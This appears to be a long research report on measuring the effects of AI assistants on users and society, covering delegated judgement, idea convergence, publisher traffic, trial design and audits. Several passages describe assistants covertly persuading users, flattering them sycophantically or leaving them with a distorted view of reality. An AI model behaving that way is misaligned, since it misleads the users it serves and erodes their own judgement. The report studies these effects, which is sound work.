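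Even a one-point shift could decide a close election, if the effect were real and a company pushed all its users in the same direction. But outsiders would have a good chance of catching the company, because covert persuasion has to appear in the assistant's answers. Auditors can ask an assistant the same questions every week and check whether its answers start to favour one side.

### Handing over judgement

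Users may also ask an assistant to make judgements and decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic's software screened and rated the conversations without showing researchers the text. It looked for conversations that could leave users with a false picture of reality, and for those in which users relied on Claude for moral judgements or handed over personal decisions and actions. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send them.

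Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of a distorted view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When moderate cases are included, at least one of the three risks occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

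These percentages mostly describe a risk, not harm that had occurred. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending a message that Claude wrote, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are higher, since many people who regret a message never tell the assistant. But the rates could also be too high, because the software may have counted some moderate cases as severe. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, on a scale of only four levels.

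The team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that was not theirs, and these users had often expressed regret. Ratings seem to reflect this kind of harm only once the user has noticed it. A company that trained its model on these ratings would reward some of the conversations that mislead people.

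Anthropic's own training may avoid the worst of this. The team tested a reward model of the kind used in that training, using 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to make people's judgements for them. Choosing the answers the model scored highest did not make this behaviour much more or less common.

Moderate and severe risks became more common in conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, including on the personal subjects where they were already most common. The researchers could not say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more open about their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Deferring to an assistant can also be sensible. Someone who struggles to write a difficult letter may express their own wishes better with Claude's help, but researchers often can't tell from a single conversation whether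 the help had that effect.

### When everyone gets the same good idea

Millions of people now ask a handful of models similar questions, so their ideas and ways of writing may become more alike. If 100 people each picked a business idea at random from the same 50 possibilities, together they would suggest about 43 different ideas. If an assistant steered all of them towards the best 10, the average suggestion would improve, but the group would have only 10 ideas to choose from.

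Denton and colleagues cite several studies that suggest AI makes people's work more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that generative AI made individuals' work more creative but reduced the diversity of the work as a whole. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch found in 2025 that brainstorming with ChatGPT produced a narrower range of ideas. Judging each story or idea separately would miss this loss of diversity, but researchers can find it by comparing all the work produced with AI with all the work produced without it.

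Convergence is harmless, or even welcome, when a question, such as how to treat a burn, has a right answer. It does more harm in research, art and business, where one unusual idea can be worth more than many good ones. People can partly counteract it by thinking before they ask the assistant, or by using different models. Measuring how much they do so outside experiments would require studying published writing, where fashion and copying also make people sound alike.

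### Publishers and public forums

Much of the information in assistants' answers comes from articles and discussions that people have put on the web. A reader who gets an answer from ChatGPT has less reason to visit the site it came from, so the publisher loses a chance to show an ad or sell a subscription.

Some staff at OpenAI and Microsoft expected AI products to harm publishers. On 17 September 2026 a court filing in the publishers' case against the two companies made some of their internal messages public. Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* that Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that AI products were already "largely substitutive" for publishers' work and would become more so as they improved. Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, called the alleged copying perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human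 history". Microsoft staff also wrote of a "doom loop" for the web, presumably a cycle in which publishers lose readers and produce less, leaving the assistants with less to draw on.

The messages are good evidence of what well-placed employees believed, but the publishers chose the quotations to support their case, and the messages don't show how many readers were lost. Even a fall in a newspaper's visits would not prove that ChatGPT was the cause, because readers also leave for video and social media, and search engines now answer many questions on their own pages. A fairer test would compare changes in visits to articles that an assistant can easily replace, such as recipes or explanations of tax rules, with changes in visits to articles on the same site that it can't.

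Public forums depend on unpaid contributions. When someone asks on a forum how to fix an error in a program, the question and answer stay there for the next person to find. If they ask an assistant instead, the exchange stays private. Denton and colleagues relay an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar that much of what a society knows accumulates as a by-product of individuals' efforts to learn. When people get answers on demand, they may learn less and contribute less to what everyone can use. Denton and colleagues present this as speculation, not as a measured effect.

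### How every user can gain while the shared resource shrinks

In a hypothetical forum, people help one another with home solar panels. At first, its archive covers 90% of owners' problems. An owner needs 20 minutes to find an answer there, or two hours to solve a problem the archive doesn't cover. An assistant trained on the archive gives the archived answers in 5 minutes and cuts the time for other problems to 100 minutes.

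Nearly everyone switches to the assistant, and hardly anyone posts on the forum. New panel models come out with new faults, but the solutions stay in private chats. A few years later, the forum's archive covers only 40% of problems.

| | Average time using the forum | Average time using the assistant | Time the assistant saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first (90% covered) | 30 minutes | 14.5 minutes | 15.5 minutes |
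| A few years later (40% covered) | 80 minutes | 62 minutes | 18 minutes |

Each owner is right to use the assistant in both periods. An owner who went back to the forum while the others did not would spend 18 more minutes on each problem, and one person's posts would hardly improve the archive. Yet all the owners now spend twice as long on a problem as they did before the assistant arrived.

A randomised trial would not reveal the loss. Researchers who assigned half the owners to the assistant and half to the forum would find that the assistant saved 15.5 minutes in the first period and 18 in the second, and might conclude that it had become more valuable. Both groups depend on the same archive, so its decline slows both and largely disappears from the comparison. Following individual users for years would show that repairs were taking longer, but not whether the assistant or the new panels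 were the cause. To find out, researchers would have to compare whole communities that had adopted assistants to different degrees.

The outcome depends on how well the assistant handles problems that nobody has written about. If it could work out an unknown fault from the manufacturer's manual in 10 minutes, the average in the second period would be 8 minutes, and the decline of the archive would hardly matter. This is increasingly realistic for programming, where a model can test its own solution. It is much less realistic for local news, because an assistant cannot deduce what a town council decided last night; somebody has to attend the meeting and publish an account.

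## Why are these effects hard to measure?

Many effects of assistants are hard to measure because they are small or rare, and most randomised trials have too few people to detect them. The solar forum's decline was hidden from such trials for a different reason.

### How many people does a trial need?

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that does not exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. To compare the averages of two equal groups on those terms, they need about

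n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each group. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. For a rare event that strikes a share p of one group and q of the other, the formula is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p + q) / (p − q)².

| What the trial should detect | People needed in each group |
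|---|---|
| An effect of d = 0.2 | 390 |
| An effect of d = 0.05 | 6,300 |
| A doubling of an outcome that strikes 1 person in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| A 10% rise in the same outcome | 16.5 million |

The three-week trial of sycophantic AI assigned about 340 people to use it, barely enough to detect the small effect it found (d = 0.20). In the trial with 235,000 people per group, the result would depend on about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. Only a company with a very large number of users could run the last trial in the table.

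Small trials can also exaggerate effects. If researchers split 140 people evenly into two groups, a difference has to reach roughly 0.33 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.06, any significant result would overstate it more than fivefold. Social media research has probably had this problem. One trial with 140 people found that a week without social media improved emotional state by 0.47 standard deviations, while a much larger experiment found an effect about an eighth of that size.

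### The largest experiment on quitting social media

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment for which Meta invited about 13 million American users before the presidential election of November 2020. The researchers paid a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. They paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone experienced quitting. At the end, 17,802 Facebook users and 13,480 Instagram users reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

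Leaving Facebook for the longer period improved a combined score by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they had tested. The Facebook effect would move a person from being happier than 50% of users to being happier than 52.4%. Psychological treatments such as mindfulness produce an average improvement of about 0.27 standard deviations.

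An effect as small as d = 0.05 can still matter in a very large population. The calculation that gave 13 million more severely lonely people per billion users for d = 0.2 gives about 2.8 million for d = 0.05. A trial with a few hundred people per group would probably miss an effect this small, and the resulting paper might reasonably report no significant effect.

But a minor flaw in a study can also produce an effect of 0.05. In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, people who quit for six weeks were about two percentage points more likely to complete the final survey. If these extra people had all been the happiest in their group, they alone would have created a difference of about 0.05. When Allcott and colleagues checked this worst case, the improvement from leaving Facebook remained above zero, but the improvement from leaving Instagram did not. Recruiting more people would not have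 helped, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias.

### People choose how much they use

Most research on social media and well-being compares people who chose to use it a lot with people who chose to use it less. A 2022 review covered 226 such studies, and scholars still disagree about what they mean. Allcott and colleagues were able to test this method against experimental results. Using the same data, they compared heavier and lighter users, adjusting for recorded traits, and also followed changes in the same people over time. Both methods gave wrong answers, with errors in unpredictable directions, and sometimes a benefit appeared as a harm or the reverse.

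Surveys that follow users of AI assistants over time may not show whether one change causes another. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, intensive use predicted later companionship, but companionship did not predict more intensive use later. Heavy use could lead to companionship, but the survey would show the same pattern if something else caused both. For example, someone who loses a job may first have more time to chat and only months later feel the need for a companion.

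Random assignment solves this problem only for the people who agree to take part. Fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed the experiment, and it excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to give up the app, who may have been the most attached to it. A trial that pays people to give up an AI companion would probably also miss the users researchers most need to study.

Few studies of any kind have compared using a chatbot with not using one, as Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) observed in *Optimising for Flourishing*.

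### Who is left to compare with?

Almost everyone in the groups that researchers usually recruit has already used an assistant. *Too Late to Prune*, an experiment on creative teamwork from February and March 2026, had 444 participants, mostly in their early twenties. Their median rating for how often they used generative AI was 4 out of 5. Researchers can take the AI away from such people for an hour, but that doesn't undo habits formed over several years.

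AI has also become part of other products. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, people in a comparison group can be exposed to AI through search engines and AI-written web pages, even if they never open a chatbot. Some researchers therefore try to restrict that group to the kind of online resources that existed in 2023.

Participants also break the rules. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), the researchers estimated that 13% of the group without AI had used it anyway. They had direct evidence for 6% and inferred the rest from sudden jumps in the length of people's answers. Some people in the AI group did not use the assistant, so the two groups differed in AI use by only about 70 percentage points. If using AI has an effect of d = 0.2, the difference between such groups is

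0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14,

and a trial needs about 800 people in each group to detect it, twice as many as before. Researchers can correct for this if they know who used AI, which is easier in a one-hour task than over a year at home.

Paying some people to stop using a product, as Meta did, creates a comparison group even when everyone already uses it. But this measures the effect of quitting, which can differ from the effect of never having used the product. If a translator gives up her AI assistant for six weeks, any skill she lost while using it may take longer than that to return.

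The measured effect of giving up an app also depends on what people do instead. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time this freed up on other apps, while people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The Instagram experiment therefore compared Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and provides little evidence about how it compares with spending an evening with friends. In a similar experiment, people paid to give up ChatGPT might switch to Gemini.

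### When effects reach the comparison group

A trial of an AI assistant will understate its benefit if employees who have the assistant share its templates with colleagues in the comparison group, who then work better too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives this example and describes two other problems. People who know they have been denied the AI may lose heart, which makes it look more useful than it is, or they may work harder to prove they don't need it, which makes it look less useful.

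Removing everyone connected to an AI user from a comparison group can introduce a new bias. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares researchers who adopted AI for writing with researchers who did not. When it excluded non-adopters who had ever written a paper with an adopter, those who remained were probably less well connected in general, which could affect their careers with or without AI.

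A better design measures the spillover. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare trial, randomly divided doctors before dividing patients. Two-thirds of the doctors saw some patients who had prepared with a chatbot and some who had not. The other third saw only patients who had not. If patients without the chatbot fare differently between the two groups of doctors, the doctors must have changed their behaviour after meeting patients who had used it. This works in a clinic because researchers know who meets whom, but friendships, job markets and public debate have no such clear boundaries.

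### Products that people use but wish did not exist

Economists usually assume that if people would demand $50 to give up a product, the product makes them better off by about that much. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students. They offered real money for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They first asked how much students would need to be paid to quit alone, then how much they would need if the other participants at their university were also being asked to quit. Finally, they asked whether students would want to be paid, or would pay, to have all participants deactivate, including themselves.

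| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted for quitting alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted when the others were also asked to quit | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users for whom the product's existence was a net loss | 64% | 48% |

Many students used the apps partly because everyone else did. The most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out. Students without an account would have paid even more than those with one to have the others quit, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. In the same test, students still placed a large positive value on map apps, which do not exclude people who don't use them, so their answers did not just reflect a general dislike of technology companies.

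On average, students thought there was about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen, so some may not have taken the third question seriously. Those who thought the deactivation was more likely valued the app's existence even more negatively. The students also stated preferences, which are not the same as measured well-being. The overall conclusion is unchanged in the version that Bursztyn and colleagues published in 2025.

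This matters for interpreting the Facebook and Instagram experiment, in which people quit while their friends stayed. Someone who quits alone may benefit less than if the whole group had quit, because they miss what their friends are doing. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could differ if many people left at once.

### The product changes before the results arrive

Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment in 2020 and released these results in April 2025. By then Meta had reduced the amount of political content in people's feeds. Assistants change faster. A one-year study of ChatGPT starting in December 2025 would have been under way when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, introduced advertising and launched dots.

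Researchers can avoid this by keeping one model fixed, as Kirk and colleagues did with an open model from Meta. The result is easier to interpret but may describe a product that hardly anyone still uses. Li and colleagues suggest that companies state exactly which version their evidence covers, including memory settings and hidden instructions.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that a user's goals can also shift over months because of age, circumstances or events outside the chat. A student who uses an assistant to pass an exam may use it the next year to get over a breakup, and a researcher who compares the two periods will find a large change that the assistant did not cause. A randomised comparison group can account for such changes, but only if people stay in the study.

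About 10% of the Facebook participants did not complete the final survey, roughly two months after the first. If a trial kept losing a tenth of its remaining participants every two months, the share left after three years would be

0.9^18 ≈ 15%.

This estimate is pessimistic because dropout usually slows once the least committed participants have left. Researchers can also pay people to stay or link their data to school and health records. Still, the people who drop out may be the ones whose lives have changed most.

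Simulated users don't drop out of studies, and software can run through years of their conversations quickly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that long simulations drift into unrealistic situations and repeat stereotypes about the people they imitate. Simulations also cannot reveal kinds of harm that are absent from the model's training data. If a simulated user becomes lonely, that is a prediction about people, which researchers still have to test by studying real users.

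### Averages can hide both harm and benefit

Suppose an assistant makes one user in ten worse off by half a standard deviation and everyone else slightly better off, by 0.056. The average effect is

0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.056 ≈ 0.

A trial that reports only the average would find no effect, although 100 million people in every billion would be substantially worse off.

The Instagram experiment may contain a milder example. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations after leaving the app. The estimates for older women and for both groups of men were less than half as large, and each could have been due to chance. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which using social media was associated with better mood in some, worse mood in others and little or no difference in the rest.

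Finding such groups takes many more people. To detect that an effect differs by 0.2 between two halves of the sample, a trial needs four times as many participants as it needs to detect an average effect of 0.2. Researchers who look at many groups will also find some by accident. If an assistant has no effect on anyone and they test 20 separate groups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

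1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Allcott and colleagues had not named young women in advance as a group to test for emotional effects. They had good reason to look at this group, since public concern about Instagram centred on young women, but another experiment would need to confirm the result. When researchers already suspect who is at risk, they can largely solve this problem by naming the group beforehand and testing new participants. This does not help them find a vulnerable group that nobody has thought of.

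### When does reliance become dependence?

A company's records could look the same whether an assistant is helping a user or the user has become dependent on it. For example, a woman might ask an assistant to check every email before she sends it. If she is dyslexic and has started applying for better jobs, the assistant is helping her. If she used to write confidently and now can't send a two-line reply without checking it, many people would say she has become dependent.

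Mitchell and colleagues report that researchers have developed questionnaires for compulsive chatbot use, unhealthy emotional attachment and behavioural dependence. Any such scale needs a cut-off, and people with different values will choose different ones. Some measures of well-being assess satisfaction, while others assess personal growth and purpose. A soothing AI companion could increase users' satisfaction while reducing their growth and sense of purpose. Mitchell and colleagues add that much of this work has a Western bias, so a scale may classify something that is normal elsewhere as unhealthy.

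Ruan and colleagues propose measuring several parts of life separately, including health, money and relationships, and not letting a gain in one cancel a serious loss in another. A rise in income, for example, would not make up for a neglected marriage. They have not settled how much weight to give each part, and they say the choice needs public debate.

Another approach is to ask people whether they would prefer the product not to exist. People rely heavily on map apps, and satellite navigation can weaken their sense of direction, yet the students in Bursztyn's experiment valued the apps highly. Users seem to accept that kind of reliance. TikTok did much worse on the same test. This approach misses harms that users do not notice, such as the loss of a skill while the assistant keeps their work at the same standard.

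### The companies hold the records

Records of conversations over months or years would help with several of these problems, but Mitchell and colleagues note that most of this data belongs to the companies that run the chatbots. Users can donate their own chats, though volunteers may differ from other users. The companies have far more data, but the results of studying it could affect their sales and lawsuits.

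Allcott and colleagues' experiment is an example of how a company and outside academics can work together. Meta sent the invitations, deactivated the accounts and supplied usage records, and several of its employees were co-authors. The outside academics took no pay and had the final say over the planned analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. These terms protect the results of a study that takes place, but they don't allow outsiders to start one that a company does not want.

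Courts can force companies to hand over more information. In 2023 dozens of US states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The trial opened in August 2026 and ended in its second week with a proposed settlement, subject to court approval. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the settlement would limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restrictions.

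*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and guaranteed $12 billion, with about $5 billion more depending on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (ABC News, 2026) describes a New Mexico case in which a jury's findings led to a $375 million penalty against Meta in March. The judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and adopt new safety measures, including restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

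The settlement is a precedent for changing a product while scientists still disagree about its effects. It does not show how large those effects are, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, internal documents and raw data. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that works on social media safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents may therefore never learn whether the new limits helped.

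The October suits against OpenAI closely resemble the case against Meta. Bernard and Hendrix note that the suits also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, building dependency and making false claims about safety. If OpenAI settled on the same terms, an auditor might learn how ChatGPT affects children but be unable to tell anyone except the states.

### Trajectory neglect

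Denton and colleagues argue that users' ratings miss harms that build up over many conversations. Li and colleagues make a similar argument about safety tests. In their hypothetical example, someone asks an assistant every week whether their latest disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. A tester who grades the replies one at a time might pass them all, even if together they make it harder for the person to consider any other explanation.

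An October 2026 paper argues that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use, because it concentrates on catastrophes, identifiable incidents and single answers. The paper calls this problem trajectory neglect. Finding no unacceptable answer in a sample does not establish that an assistant is safe for sustained use, even when the test includes several turns of conversation, if it scores only the last reply.

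These effects are hard to measure, and therefore neglected, for three reasons. First, anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves no comparable record. Second, it is difficult to tell cause from effect, because isolation can lead people to an assistant as well as result from using one. Third, testing an answer requires a clear target and a scoring rule, but to study a change in someone's life, researchers must also decide how long to follow them, what to compare them with and how much change matters.

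Mitchell and colleagues give an example in which timing changes the meaning of the same words. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring the subject, while ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may be a sign of a worsening illness. The amount of text is similar in both cases, and current models often keep poor track of the time between conversations.

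The argument about what tests of single answers can establish is sound, but those tests are still useful. Sycophancy is visible in single answers, and a company that reduced it there would probably also reduce any effects that build up from it. The three-week trial of sycophantic AI gives the broader concern some support. Li and colleagues offer no new data and present their account of how harms accumulate as a hypothesis.

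They write that difficulties in detecting a harm "are not evidence that the risk is absent", but they also caution that not every change in a user is evidence of harm, since good advice is supposed to change what people think and do. A study should therefore state beforehand which outcome would count as harmful, and why. Otherwise, a critic could treat any result as a sign of hidden damage, and no result could disprove the claim.

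Li and colleagues also consider the objection that long studies are expensive and delay useful products. They answer that a tool for one isolated task needs much less evidence than a permanent personal adviser. Privacy is another problem, because detecting a pattern over months means keeping and analysing months of intimate conversation. They want strict limits on collection and storage, which would also limit what researchers could detect.

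### How far does the comparison with social media go?

The effect of 0.060 for Facebook does not predict the effect of ChatGPT, which could be larger, smaller or beneficial. But both products record what people do, estimate what they want, adapt what they are shown and record their response. People's later choices then partly reflect what they have already seen, so a user who keeps asking for reassurance may have wanted it all along or may have learned to want it from the replies.

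Li and colleagues think assistants may tighten this loop. A feed mostly chooses among posts that other people have written, while an assistant can write a reply to the user's latest objection. It may also remember the objection next week and apply it to a different subject, such as work or shopping. They present this as a hypothesis and give no measurements of how much stronger the influence might be.

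Time spent is an even poorer measure for assistants than for social media, because usage figures don't distinguish an hour of fixing a program from an hour of discussing a quarrel. Conversations contain more information than clicks, since people explain their problems in their own words, so AI companies have a better chance of noticing harm than social media companies had. Outsiders have a worse chance, because private chats, unlike public posts, are visible only to the user and the company.

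The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found may also take a different form with AI assistants. TikTok is worth less to a student whose friends have left it, but ChatGPT can write a letter just as well if nobody else uses it. The pressure to use an assistant is more likely to come from competition. A student who writes her own essays may get lower marks than classmates who use an assistant, and all of them might prefer that nobody had the option. Similarly, the researchers found that 44% of people who had bought luxury brands would rather live in a world without them. This kind of trap seems much less likely for AI companions, which people mostly use in private.

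Early social media also provided a better natural experiment. Facebook opened to American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, so economists could compare students who had access with students who were still waiting. They estimated that access to the site, which did not yet have a news feed, worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world on the same day, so there was no comparable group of students still waiting for access.

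## Which kinds of evidence would help, and who could produce them?

ChatGPT's ads had a staggered launch, although ChatGPT itself did not, so researchers can make some of the comparisons that Facebook's early staggered launch allowed. Other kinds of study need volunteers, a company's cooperation or legal powers.

### Staggered launches

Ads reached American users in February 2026 and British users by 11 August, according to OpenAI. Suppose that over those six months, average trust in ChatGPT fell from 7.0 to 6.7 out of 10 in the United States and from 7.0 to 6.9 in Britain. The estimated effect of ads would be

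(6.7 − 7.0) − (6.9 − 7.0) = −0.2.

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as a new model, but not the effect of a scandal that only Americans heard about.

Kaiser and Schulze used this design to estimate how ads affected unpaid visits to shops. It costs little if the data already exist, as their sales records did, but nobody can now survey users' trust as it was in January. The gaps between launches can also be too short for slow effects to appear. The European Union got ads about two weeks after Britain did, so we would learn very little from comparing Britain with Ireland. If companies announced launch dates a few months ahead, outsiders could survey users before and after.

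### Paid breaks from use

Paying existing users to take a break from AI assistants shows what changes when they stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up all AI assistants, 306 for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from any device. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks.

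Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Two weeks after the break, the gap in loneliness was 0.16. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, general well-being or time spent working. When they asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% little or no change. About 8% mentioned asking other people for help instead of asking AI.

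This is the best evidence so far that even practical use of an assistant can reduce human contact, but it needs replication. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the one they found. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. About 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. In the worst case, this imbalance could produce a larger difference than the one measured, though the estimates were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for it. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, but people who used it more each day did not, which is hard to explain if AI simply takes up hours that people would have spent with friends.

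Payments to participants totalled about $40,000 at most, so other teams could afford to repeat the trial with more people. Like Meta's experiment, the trial measured the effect of quitting the product, not of never having used it. Both also excluded people who wanted more than a set amount to quit, which in this trial was $40 a week.

### Long randomised trials

Few people would stay off AI for a year, so it would be more realistic for a long trial to compare two kinds of assistant. One group could use an ordinary assistant, and the other a version that flatters less or one that asks users to attempt a task before it helps. After a year, researchers could test what participants can do unaided and ask participants' friends how their friendship has changed.

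Such a trial needs about 1,570 people in each group at the end to detect an effect of 0.1. If 40% drop out, it has to start with about 5,200 people in total. Paying each of them $20 a month would cost up to $1.25 million. Keeping the two versions stable for a year would be a bigger obstacle, because it requires either the company's help or an open model. The trial would still be far too small to detect rare harms.

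Mitchell and colleagues compare trials, field studies of people's ordinary use, and simulations. Trials can isolate the effect of one feature, but the setting is artificial. Field studies cover many tasks and kinds of people, but events outside the chat can distort the results. Simulations let researchers explore dangerous conversations without exposing anyone to them. The three work best together. For example, a simulation might suggest that an assistant with memory reinforces a grudge, a field study could show how often such conversations occur, and a trial could test whether switching memory off helps.

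### Company holdout groups

A holdout group is a random set of users whom a company keeps on an older or feature-free version for a long time. In 2013, for example, Facebook began keeping ads out of the newsfeeds of 0.5% of its users. It assigned people at random when they joined and kept them in the same group for as long as they used Facebook.

In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. In 2022 they offered 53,083 people in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month, and told them that the offer would be real for a randomly chosen few. The median user wanted $31.95 to leave among people without ads and $31.04 among people with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study could reliably detect a gap of $3.18, so it is unlikely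 that ads reduce Facebook's value by more than about a tenth. Either the ads bothered people little, or the useful things people discovered through them made up for the annoyance.

No outsider could have run this experiment. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and a fifth had done so during the research. Among people who saw the survey invitation, 3.1% of those without ads completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of those with ads, so the two groups of respondents may have differed in other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that they compared individual users' Facebook with and without ads, so they did not measure the effect of removing ads from Facebook altogether, which would also change prices and the service itself.

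### A year-long test of ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI could run a better version of the Facebook experiment by recruiting participants before assigning them to groups.

1. Before ads start in a new country, OpenAI invites adults on the free plan to answer four paid surveys over a year. Suppose 150,000 agree. The consent form explains that some features, including ads, will differ between participants.
2. Software randomly assigns half of them to see ads as usual and half to see none. Both groups get the same model and the same daily message limit. Free users who have turned off ads can't serve as the comparison group, because they chose to do so and get fewer messages.
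3. Participants answer a survey at the start and after four, eight and twelve months.
4. Researchers keep everyone in their original group for the analysis, even those who later buy a subscription.

The researchers would choose three main outcomes in advance and measure them at twelve months: how much people regret their recent purchases, how far they trust ChatGPT's advice, and how much money they would want for giving it up for a month. More regret, less trust or a smaller sum would count as harm, and the opposite as a benefit. The researchers would also plan to examine people on below-average incomes separately, because Friedler and colleagues found more ads on accounts from poorer neighbourhoods.

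With three outcomes, the researchers should accept only about a 1.7% risk of a false alarm on each, which changes the 1.96 in the usual formula to 2.39. To detect an effect of 0.02, they need

n = 2 × (2.39 + 0.84)² / 0.02² ≈ 52,000

people in each group. If 30% drop out, 52,500 remain. An effect of 0.02 is tiny for one person but could matter across a billion free users. If ads had no effect, the margin of error would be about 0.015 either way, so the result would be much more informative than a statement that trust "remained strong".

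At $10 per survey, participants would receive up to $6 million. OpenAI would lose about $75,000 in ad income, using Kaiser and Schulze's estimate of $1 per free user a year. Together, these costs are about 0.3% of a year's advertising income at the rate before the holidays.

The rules for publishing the results matter as much as the sample size. A university team would publicly register the study plan before the first ad appeared and publish all three results, whatever they were, within six months of the last survey. OpenAI would have 30 days to check the text for personal data and trade secrets, but could not change the findings. If OpenAI stopped the test early, the team would publish the results so far and the reason for stopping.

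Both groups would use the same model, so the test would miss a gradual shift towards shopping in ChatGPT's answers. To detect that shift, the team could ask every new version the same 1,000 questions and count how often the answers mention products. The test would also miss the benefit of any free access the ads pay for.

### Donated chats linked to surveys

Users can obtain their own chat histories and give them to researchers, who can compare the conversations with survey answers over several years. Researchers don't need the companies' agreement to do this. In the EU, data protection law gives people a right to their own data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect the histories of 300 people. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated 202,590 conversations spanning more than three years. The donors came from an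 online work platform and two-thirds were men, so they do not represent those countries' users.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that Character.AI users were more likely to donate their chats if they confided more in the chatbots, and less likely if they used them more intensively. Researchers who relied on donated chats alone might therefore miss some of the heaviest users. The problem seems smaller for general assistants. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found no large differences in demographics or amount of use between established ChatGPT users who donated and those who did not.

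Donated chats can show the order of events, but not what would have happened without the assistant. They also contain private details, such as a friend's illness, that the people concerned never agreed to share. The Character.AI study let donors delete passages before uploading, but this protects other people only if donors think to delete the passages about them.

### Test accounts and simulated users

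In an audit with test accounts, researchers pose as users and record what a product shows them. Friedler and colleagues studied ChatGPT's ads this way with 91 accounts. Audits are cheap enough for a university team and don't need the company's permission. They can reveal bias in answers, ads in the wrong places and changes from month to month, but they can't measure effects on real people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) also points out that it is hard for outsiders to build accounts that represent real users. AI agents can now run such accounts, which makes larger audits practical.

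Researchers often need false identities for test accounts, and they hide that the accounts are tests so that the product treats them as ordinary users. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) examines how laws against deception can hinder this work. A legal exemption for registered audits that do not harm other users would place little burden on companies.

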